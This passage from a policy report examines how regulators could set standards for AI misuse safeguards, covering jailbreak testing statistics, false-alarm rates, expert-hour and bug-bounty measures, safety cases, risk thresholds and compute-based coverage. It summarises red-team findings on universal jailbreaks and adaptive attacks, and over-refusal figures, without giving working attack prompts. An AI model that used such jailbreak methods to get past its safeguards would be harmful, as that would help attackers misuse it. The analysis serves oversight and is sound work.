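A company that finds a dangerous ability in its model can still release the model if it shows that its safeguards will keep attackers from using that ability. The hypothetical company Larch did this when it filtered answers about pathogens and assessed the risk again. Under the European Commission's Code, safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", given how the company releases the model. One form of pressure is the jailbreak, any technique that gets past a model's safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how many attempts a safeguard must withstand, how skilled the attackers are or how often they may succeed.

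### The main kinds of safeguard

| Safeguard | How it works | What testers can count |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model learns to decline dangerous requests | Harmful requests it answers and harmless ones it refuses |
| Input and output filters | Separate software reads requests and answers, and blocks suspicious ones | Missed requests and false alarms |
| Account monitoring | The company looks for patterns across a customer's requests, and can suspend or report the customer | How much an attacker achieves before losing the account |
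| Vetted access | Only customers whose identity and purpose the company has checked can use some functions | Impostors who pass the check |
| Staged release | A small group gets the model first, and others follow if no serious problem appears | How quickly the company finds and fixes problems |

Companies layer several of these safeguards, which works best if the layers have different weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company therefore trains the model's refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from its filters.

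Layered safeguards also make test results harder to interpret. OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the public product's filters, so the results probably understate how well the product is protected. Testing the whole product would be more realistic, but a strong layer might hide a weak one. Filters and account monitoring also work only when the company runs the model itself, so they do not protect copies of an open-weight model that others run.

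### Three thousand failed attacks

The most obvious measure for a standard to use is the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose testers attack Larch's safeguards 3,000 times and fail every time. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of 3,000 independent failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. Larch could therefore report, with 95% confidence, that at most about one attack in a thousand succeeds.

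Even a success rate of 0.1% per attempt may be too high, because an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Larch would need about 30,000 failed attempts without a success to lower the upper bound to 0.01%.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that future attacks will resemble the tests. Real attackers learn from each refusal and change their approach, so their thousandth attempt may be much more likely to work than their first. The testers' attempts may also be too similar to count separately. If the 3,000 prompts were rewordings of 30 techniques, and each technique either worked in every wording or in none, Larch would effectively have 30 observations, and the upper bound would be about 10%. Successful attacks aren't independent either, because one person can publish a working jailbreak and thousands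 can copy it.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used automated attacks to pursue 7,826 harmful aims, with three other models judging every apparent success. The two Anthropic models resisted most attacks, including nearly all of those that disguised a request in a fixed way. Attacks that adapted to the model's answers caused most of the remaining failures. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a related problem with tests of monitoring systems, where the choice of attack strategy can make the results misleading.

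OpenAI uses a better measure for adaptive attacks. Its automated attackers converse with the model and adjust their strategy, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. A standard could fix *n* and describe the attacker, although the result would apply only to attackers of that kind.

### One hundred thousand false alarms

Like China's test, a standard for safeguards would also have to limit how often they block harmless requests. This is difficult when misuse is rare. Suppose customers send Larch 100 million requests, of which 100 are attempts at serious misuse. Larch's filter catches 99% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else:

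- True alarms: 99% of 100 is 99.
- False alarms: 0.1% of the other 99,999,900 is about 100,000.

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If staff spent five minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all would take more than 8,000 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in a million.

Whether 100,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what each one triggers. If the filter only blocks the answer, one ordinary request in a thousand fails, which most customers would probably tolerate. If each alarm closed an account or led to a police report, the filter would be unusable. When Anthropic's filters block a request to Claude Fable 5, the request goes to an older model instead, so a false alarm does less harm.

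Account monitoring can help because it combines several weak signals. Suppose the 100 million requests come from 5 million customers who send 20 each, and five of them send all the misuse. If staff review only accounts with at least two alarms, they will almost certainly see all five attackers, along with about 940 innocent customers. In practice they would see more innocent customers, since a security researcher or virologist may trigger the filter every day. An attacker could also spread the work over many accounts.

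### Requests without an agreed answer

Counting a safeguard's mistakes requires knowing the right response to each request, and for many requests people disagree about what that is. For example, a hospital technician looking for software flaws should get help, but a criminal who sends the same code should not. Requests that can serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose are called dual-use.

Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. Its filters should block all prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware or the sabotage of a power grid, and allow benign ones, such as debugging. High-risk dual-use requests include writing code to exploit a flaw. Security professionals write such code as part of their ordinary work, but Anthropic plans to block these requests until it can better identify who is asking.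 Low-risk dual-use requests include looking for flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic deliberately blocks many of these too, to reduce the chance of missing a more dangerous request.

Another company could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. A company that had already vetted its security customers would count a refusal to write exploit code for them as a mistake, while Anthropic would count it as a success. Some forbidden requests could also become acceptable over time. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and a rival's new model might be able to find them.

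A regulator could set pass marks only for clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests. Companies would publish their rules for the rest, and testers would check whether the model followed them. This would measure consistency in the difficult cases without assuming that officials know the right answer.

### What testing has found since 2025

The best safeguards have become much harder to defeat. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests in that field, in two leading models released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes and the second more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. With only one search per model, the ratio is a rough guide to how far the best-protected models had improved, and it does not describe the industry as a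 whole. AISI had nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

Progress on safeguards has been uneven. Xander Davies of AISI reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that attacks took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. A single grade for a model would hide that gap. Capability explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness across the models AISI compared, so more capable models are not reliably safer. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much work companies put into their defences, which is encouraging for regulators because they can require more.

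Results from 2026 are harder to compare. AISI found a universal jailbreak in the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that AISI, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 by June without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still expected somebody to find one eventually.

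The research nonprofit FAR.AI measured cost instead of time. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes running several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models and estimating what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000.

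Yet AISI did find universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. The two results may be compatible, since FAR.AI's main figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and OpenAI may have changed the safeguards between the tests. But a regulator who had seen only one result would have reached a very different view of the model depending on which one it was.

Developers' own figures also show improvement. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can overstate the improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that it built its fixed set of attack prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to score badly.

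OpenAI's biology tests are more useful because they report both kinds of mistake. The tests cover the model alone, and OpenAI drew the prompts from synthetic examples, earlier attacks and real use.

| Biology requests | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: handled safely | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use: handled safely | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless: not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

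GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.5 but was slightly less safe. Astra is much safer than Sol but refuses 2.2% of harmless requests, compared with Sol's 1.1%. Astra also does better than GPT-5.5 on all three measures, so companies can evidently reduce both unsafe answers and refusals of harmless requests over time, even if each release involves a trade-off. The dual-use row should be read more cautiously because OpenAI decided which answers counted as safe.

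### Published tests and secret tests

If a regulator publishes its attack prompts, a company can train its model on them, as it could with the questions in China's test, and raise the model's score without making it harder to attack in other ways. OpenAI tries to detect this by taking half of its fixed prompts from an attacking model that it did not use in training. This is good practice, but OpenAI still chooses both attackers.

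A published test is more informative when a model fails than when it passes. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards relies on this by listing attacks that other developers' products already withstand. A pass shows little more than that the developer has dealt with known problems. If a model fails, its developer has neglected a defence that competitors already use, and would find it hard to call its safeguards "state of the art" under the Code.

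Secret tests are harder to train for but also harder to contest, as Anthropic found in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way round some of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not immediately check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model for everyone. It complained that the government's letter did not explain the concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It also argued that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak, and that recalling models for such narrow failures would halt new releases across the industry.

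Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that argument. But since the government had not published any criteria, outsiders could not judge whether the government had overreacted. The restrictions ended on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that a new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. That figure shows that the company repaired a known weakness, but it does not measure how well the filter blocks unreported techniques.

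Regulators could combine the two kinds of test by publishing the scoring rules, the attackers' budget and the types of request, but keeping the prompts secret until after the test. The company could then see the prompts that had defeated its safeguards and ask a second laboratory to check the scoring. Testers would have to write new prompts each time, which is expensive, but the company would have a fair chance to object.

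### Expert hours and bug bounties

The hours experts spend trying to break a safeguard are a better basis for a standard than a success rate, because they allow for attackers who adapt. The Code already describes the attackers a company must be able to stop from stealing its model, including their number, budget and time. It could define "sufficiently robust" in a similar way, for example by requiring that five experienced testers with full access to the product fail to find a universal jailbreak after 200 hours each.

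Under that rule, GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards would have failed on the first day. Fable 5 might have passed, depending on how the testers spent their thousands of hours. The number would need regular revision because better tools can make an hour of work far more productive. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert hours also measure only the effort needed to find a jailbreak the first time. Once somebody publishes it, a novice may need just a few minutes to use it.

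Bug bounties, payments to people who report weaknesses, bring in more attackers than a company could hire. The Code lists them as one way to monitor a model after release. It also requires companies to give suitable independent evaluators free access to a model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one. Companies must not retaliate against those who test responsibly, and they normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

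An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of safety unless officials know how many skilled people tried to claim it. The size of the reward also matters, because a criminal may pay more. A bounty is therefore better for finding failures than for deciding whether safeguards meet a standard.

### Response time

If every safeguard will probably fail at some point, a standard could limit how long the failure lasts. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest that developers fix a dangerous weakness within one month. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level after a universal jailbreak appears, because beginners need time to turn the model's help into an attack. They stress that one month is arbitrary and would be too slow if an attacker could cause great harm in a few days, as may be possible with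 some cyberattacks.

Officials can measure response time more easily than robustness, but they need to decide when it starts and ends. If it starts when a company learns of a jailbreak, a company that searches less carefully for jailbreaks will appear to respond as fast as one that searches more carefully. It should end only when someone has confirmed that the fix works. After AISI reported its jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

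The deadline should also depend on how serious the failure is, but the industry has no agreed scale for severity. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale that rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that let a model find a critical, previously unknown software flaw would be rated serious, but finding the same flaw would score zero once ordinary scanners could detect it. The scale would help officials ignore trivial failures if someone other than the developer could check the score.

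### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes the idea from British defence standards and distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse risk. A developer can argue that its model lacks the ability to cause serious harm or, if the model has that ability, that safeguards control the risk.

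Clymer and colleagues work through the second kind for beginners with less than $30,000 to spend. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Paid testers then try to get answers to these requests, and the developer records how many answers they get per hour spent evading the safeguards. The developer leaves the testers' accounts open but adds to their hours the time they would have lost to each ban, which it estimates from a separate test of how hard it is to open new accounts.

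The developer uses these times to estimate how much the safeguards reduce risk. If an attacker would need 100 hours with an unrestricted model and another 60 to get round the safeguards, the project now takes 160 hours, and some people will give up before then. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × *P*

where *a* is the number of people who try each year, *D* is the average damage from a success, and *P* is the average chance of success, given how long people are willing to keep trying. The added risk is *R* with the protected model minus *R* with no model at all.

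Suppose 50 people a year attempt an attack that would cause €1 billion of damage if it succeeded. Each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model, 1% with an unrestricted model and 0.3% with the protected one. The unrestricted model would add €450 million of expected damage a year, and the protected one €100 million. If 500 people tried, the protected model would add €1 billion a year with the same safeguards.

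Nobody knows the number of attackers, and Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. Too much caution would produce constant false warnings, and a large error in *a* could outweigh the careful work on jailbreaks.

A safety case is still more useful to an official than a success rate alone, because the company must connect its tests to actual harm and state the assumptions that link the two. The official could, for instance, accept Larch's figures for evasion time but reject its estimate of how many people will try. The company would also have to keep testing after release and update the argument when new jailbreaks appeared. But a safety case always concludes that the risk is below some threshold, and the method cannot determine what that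 threshold should be.

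## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

In the EU, the company first sets the threshold that a safety case must meet, and officials can contest its judgement later. The AI Act, the Code and the three state laws contain no figure for how likely a catastrophe may be before a model is too dangerous to release.

### Tiers, margins and the word "acceptable"

Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's Code requires Larch, the hypothetical signatory, to define risk tiers for each of the four specified risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, though Larch may add other measures, such as an estimate of harm. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For other systemic risks, Larch may choose a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

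Suppose Larch decides to apply its strictest biological safeguards once novices with the model complete a harmless laboratory exercise 1.5 times as often as novices without it. Its trial gives a ratio of 1.3. Larch must then add a safety margin to allow for abilities the tests missed, later improvements to the model, and people getting around safeguards. A 20% margin would raise the ratio to 1.56 and trigger the strictest safeguards, but a 10% margin would raise it only to 1.43, which is below the threshold. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so Larch's choice between two defensible percentages can determine whether those safeguards apply.

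Larch must also justify how its tiers ensure that each risk is acceptable, but the Code never defines "acceptable". To defend a threshold at a ratio of 1.5, Larch must itself estimate how much harm that ratio would cause and decide how much harm is tolerable. It must then do the same for the overall risk. Four unrelated dangers that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe have a combined chance of about 4 in 10,000, so a company could find each risk acceptable separately and still have too much risk in total.

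Measure 4.2 lets Larch proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It also requires Larch to act if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, for instance because a planned upgrade would use up the margin.

### Numerical targets in other industries

Regulators of several dangerous industries have published the level of risk they accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give these examples:

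| Industry | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US civil aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
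| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

Where a regulator sets two limits on risk, operators whose risk falls between them must usually keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate that the aviation limit allows one catastrophic failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so no manufacturer can test directly whether an aircraft meets it. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail, which happens often enough to count, and calculate how often several would fail together. If an aircraft needs only one of three independent systems, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once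 in a billion hours. Accident investigations and routine flights then reveal what the calculation missed, such as a shared power supply that can disable all three systems at once.

Nuclear engineers make similar calculations but have fewer accidents to learn from, so they also use structured expert judgement. A numerical target therefore requires some way of checking the estimates that go into it, but not a long record of disasters.

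AI developers have much less evidence on which to base risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues point out that there is little data from past incidents and that researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. Misuse is even harder to predict because, unlike a worn valve in a reactor, an attacker can look for the weakest point in the safety system. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), cyberattackers constantly adapt to new defences, so estimates based on past attacks soon become obsolete.

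Good data would not settle how much risk to accept. Swiss limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people are 100,000 times as strict as British ones, although the two sets of limits cover different activities.

### Risk thresholds for AI

Most tiers in companies' safety frameworks are capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do. A risk threshold instead limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might cap how much a model may increase the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

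Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds because such thresholds deal directly with what the public cares about and measure different dangers in the same units. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for biology and cyber offence might accept far more deaths from one than from the other without noticing.

The main objection is that estimates of AI risk are unreliable. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, which would make it harder for any one of them to influence the overall estimate. For now, they advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

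Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI have tried to make the estimates more rigorous. For each attack scenario, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Experts estimate a range for each quantity, first for attackers without AI and then for attackers using a model with particular benchmark scores. A computer draws many random combinations from these ranges to show how widely the total damage could vary. The result might be a 10% chance of more than $1 billion of damage in a year.

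Numbers like this are easier to correct than labels such as "moderate". If the method predicted a tenfold rise in damage and none occurred, reviewers would know something was wrong. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models are hard to validate because data on harm from AI are scarce. A companion report on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), also tries using language models to simulate experts. Simulated experts would make the work cheaper to repeat, but they provide no new evidence of how often attacks succeed.

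### An illustrative calculation of expected deaths

Suppose, purely for illustration, that without a new model there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is then 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 a year.

Applying the biology trial's estimate for a typical task (1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62) to the attack gives:

| Multiplier | Expected deaths a year | Change |
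|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 7.4 | 2.6 fewer |
| 1.4 | 14 | 4 more |
| 2.62 | 26.2 | 16.2 more |

A regulator that tolerated five extra expected deaths a year would allow the model if it used the central estimate, but not if it used the highest one. Somebody therefore has to decide how cautious to be about uncertainty, as well as how many deaths to tolerate. A company that follows the Code decides how cautious to be when it chooses its safety margin.

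The calculation is also unsound as a prediction, because the trial measured success at tasks rather than attacks. Murray and colleagues multiply four quantities, and the trial's result bears on only part of one, the chance that an attempt succeeds. A model might also encourage more people to attempt an attack, which the trial could not measure.

Multiplying the tasks' uplifts together doesn't solve the problem. If an attack consisted of five independent tasks and a model made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all five would rise about 5.4 times, giving 54 expected deaths. With a multiplier of 2.62 per task, the yearly chance of an attack would be 123%, which is impossible. In the trial, the estimated uplift for the whole core sequence was 1.32, slightly lower than for a typical task.

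An expected number of deaths also doesn't show how large the worst event could be. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 0.001% chance of a million deaths both give an average of 10, but a society might reasonably fear the second more. Many regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. Under the British standard for transporting dangerous substances, the 1% starting point is 100 times the unacceptable level, and the increase from 1% to 1.4% is 40 times that level. Koessler and colleagues recommend expressing such increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

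### Company tiers in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

The outcome depended heavily on the threshold's wording, which had just changed. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, develop weapons capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic revised the threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it published the system card. Under the new wording, which also appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model must be able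 to replace the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. A well-funded team using the model would have to be able to do what otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The revision also lowered the required scale of harm to a level comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

Mythos 5 would probably have been closer to the threshold under the February wording. Anthropic said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern", and the new text is more specific. Outsiders cannot easily rule out that the company moved the threshold to keep a model below it, though the timing does not prove this. Crossing the threshold would not have blocked the release anyway. For models above it, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

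OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities on 1 September 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began a limited rollout two days later. It reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The designation therefore limited who could use which abilities but did not keep the model off the market. That may be reasonable if the restrictions work. If "Critical" is the highest tier on OpenAI's cyber scale, the Code would require the company to add another, because at least one tier must remain unreached.

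Anthropic has also struggled to define when AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. In February, it set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of past progress into one. It clarified the definition in April and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In November, Anthropic declared in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that in a system card dated the day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's rate of progress. The Code requires tiers for models, so assessments of individual models might miss a danger that comes from the pace of a company's research.

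### Pledges that depend on rivals

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026 because it feared that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

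The old pledge had exceptions too. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace how the policy's treatment of rivals changed:

| Version | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|
| First, 2023 | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Second, 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or would soon pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent protection, and it would urge the US government to act |
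| Third, 2026 | It starts from a lower level of safeguards and promises more if it has a clear lead or its rivals have strong protections |

The second version let Anthropic do less if a rival behaved badly, whereas the third requires it to do more if all its relevant rivals behave well. Both new promises to delay apply only to models that meet the threshold for accelerating AI research. Neither applies if Anthropic has no clear lead and even one relevant rival is careless. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause if it wants to. If it justifies going ahead largely by the danger that rivals' models already pose, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve.

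Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to see the change more favourably. They point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They also value the regular reports in which Anthropic now assesses overall risk and explains why it is going ahead. Still, they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that others will weaken their own pledges. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, is harsher and describes the change as a move from hard barriers to arguments that the company itself finds reasonable.

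Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that a company might act recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. If every company reasoned this way, all of them could accept more risk than any would choose alone. Williams and Freund argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should campaign harder for stronger regulation.

Anthropic has since voluntarily slowed some of its work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. A company can therefore slow down without a formal pledge, but Anthropic could shorten the waiting period if competition became fiercer.

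Measure 4.2 of the Code contains no exception for rivals' conduct. Anthropic signed the Code, so it is still committed to proceeding only when it finds the systemic risks acceptable, even though it dropped its own pledge. It could try to define "acceptable" partly by comparison with rivals, but it would have to justify this to the AI Office.

### Companies, regulators or the public

Companies know their models best and can quickly redraw a misplaced tier. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, a pace few regulators could match. But knowing what a model can do gives a company no special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept. Under Anthropic's policy, the final judgement normally belongs to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

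Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. A regulator can apply the same threshold to every company, and governments have intelligence that companies lack about attackers and weaknesses in society's defences. However, officials would need enough expertise to check each company's estimates or produce their own. An official threshold could also give unreliable figures more authority than they deserve.

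The case for public deliberation is that the hardest questions are value judgements rather than technical questions, such as how much weight to give future generations, how to compare medical advances with the chance of an attack, and how cautious to be when experts disagree. US nuclear regulators consulted the public when they developed safety goals, and compared the risks of nuclear power with those of coal. In November 2026, the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group called for Europe to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. Their statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, also calls for safeguarding democratic accountability, but its summary does not propose an acceptable level of risk.

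Public deliberation also has limits. A citizens' panel could not see classified evidence about weapons, and most people would struggle to judge the difference between a 1 in 100,000 risk and a 1 in 10 million risk. The people at risk may also live far from those who decide how much risk is acceptable, since a European model could be used in an attack anywhere. The Code lists surveys and community consultations as ways for companies to gather information, but the people consulted have no vote on whether the risk is acceptable.

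A legislature could consult the public and then set a limit on harm. A regulator would decide which scenarios count and how large the safety margin should be, and companies would design capability tiers to stay within the limit. While estimates of harm remain poor, exceeding the limit could lead to further tests and a review by the regulator instead of an automatic ban. Before setting any limit, a government could require each company to state, in common units, how much harm it thinks each of its tiers would allow. Even if the figures were inaccurate, officials could see whether one company was willing to accept ten times as much harm as another, and ask why.

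## Whether the rules cover the right models and can be kept up to date

A limit on acceptable risk has no effect on a model the law does not cover. The EU, the three US states and South Korea identify the most dangerous models mainly by the computation used to train them, with South Korea setting its threshold by decree. Companies can easily measure computation, but it is only loosely related to danger, and the EU's threshold dates from 2023.

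### Why laws count computation

A company can't test a model it hasn't trained yet, but it knows how many chips it has reserved and for how long, so it can work out in advance whether the law will apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give another reason for using training computation as the measure. A model's abilities depend on both its number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) and the amount of training data, and computation combines the two in one number. The Commission accepts that this number is "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

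For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula suits models that use all their parameters for every token.

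Suppose Larch, the hypothetical signatory of the Code, trains a model with 100 billion parameters:

| Training tokens | Computation | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | Below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ |
| 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | The EU presumes high-impact capabilities |
| About 167 trillion | 10²⁶ | At the threshold in California, New York and Illinois |

The extra 5 trillion tokens in the second row might make the model somewhat better, but its abilities don't change abruptly at 10²⁵. Crossing that threshold nevertheless means Larch has to meet all four duties in Article 55.

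Companies can also estimate computation from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. At half their peak speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the EU threshold in about 23 days. They would take nearly eight months to reach the threshold in the American state laws, so those laws cover far fewer models, even without their revenue test.

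The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. If Larch reports 9 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. Larch must document its assumptions and keep tracking the total as training continues. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, and it may learn this before training starts.

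### Errors in both directions

The count includes the computation used to generate private training data, even data that the company throws away. It excludes safety tests and failed experiments. When a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, a process called distillation, the count also excludes the training of the larger "parent" model. Suppose one company uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a large model, and another uses 3 × 10²⁴ to train a small model to copy its answers. The small model may gain much of the large one's ability while its count stays well below the threshold.

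Better training methods have a similar effect. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations would take 5 × 10²⁴ two years later.

Article 51 covers any general-purpose model that matches the most advanced ones, even if it is below the threshold. But a company has to notify officials only when its model crosses the threshold or when it heavily modifies a model that is already covered, so officials would have to find the other models themselves.

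The opposite error is to cover models that are no longer near the frontier. In the statement published with the European Commission's Code, the chairs noted that the threshold applied to only a handful of models when the Act passed. They cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years, although they had written the Code for 5 to 15 providers. By April 2026, tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

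One company can have many models, so these numbers do not show how many companies the duties will cover. In late August 2026, the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request does not mean that a company has a model with systemic risk, but officials are evidently looking at many more companies than the 15 providers at the top of the chairs' range.

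A company whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, using benchmark results or forecasts of them. The company bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The chairs asked for a "rapid and reliable" way to contest the presumption. The guidelines describe the procedure but give no deadline for the decision, so a company with a strong case could spend months complying with rules that were not meant for it.

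### A protein model outside the rules

A specialised model may be dangerous without being general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and ESM3 predicts the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download. The larger ones, with 7 billion and 98 billion, are available only through the developer's service, which filters requests for safety.

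Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and that they have not tested them. They also cite researchers who doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real danger. The case for regulating ESM3 is therefore plausible but unproven, and a duty to assess the risk would be most useful in roughly this situation.

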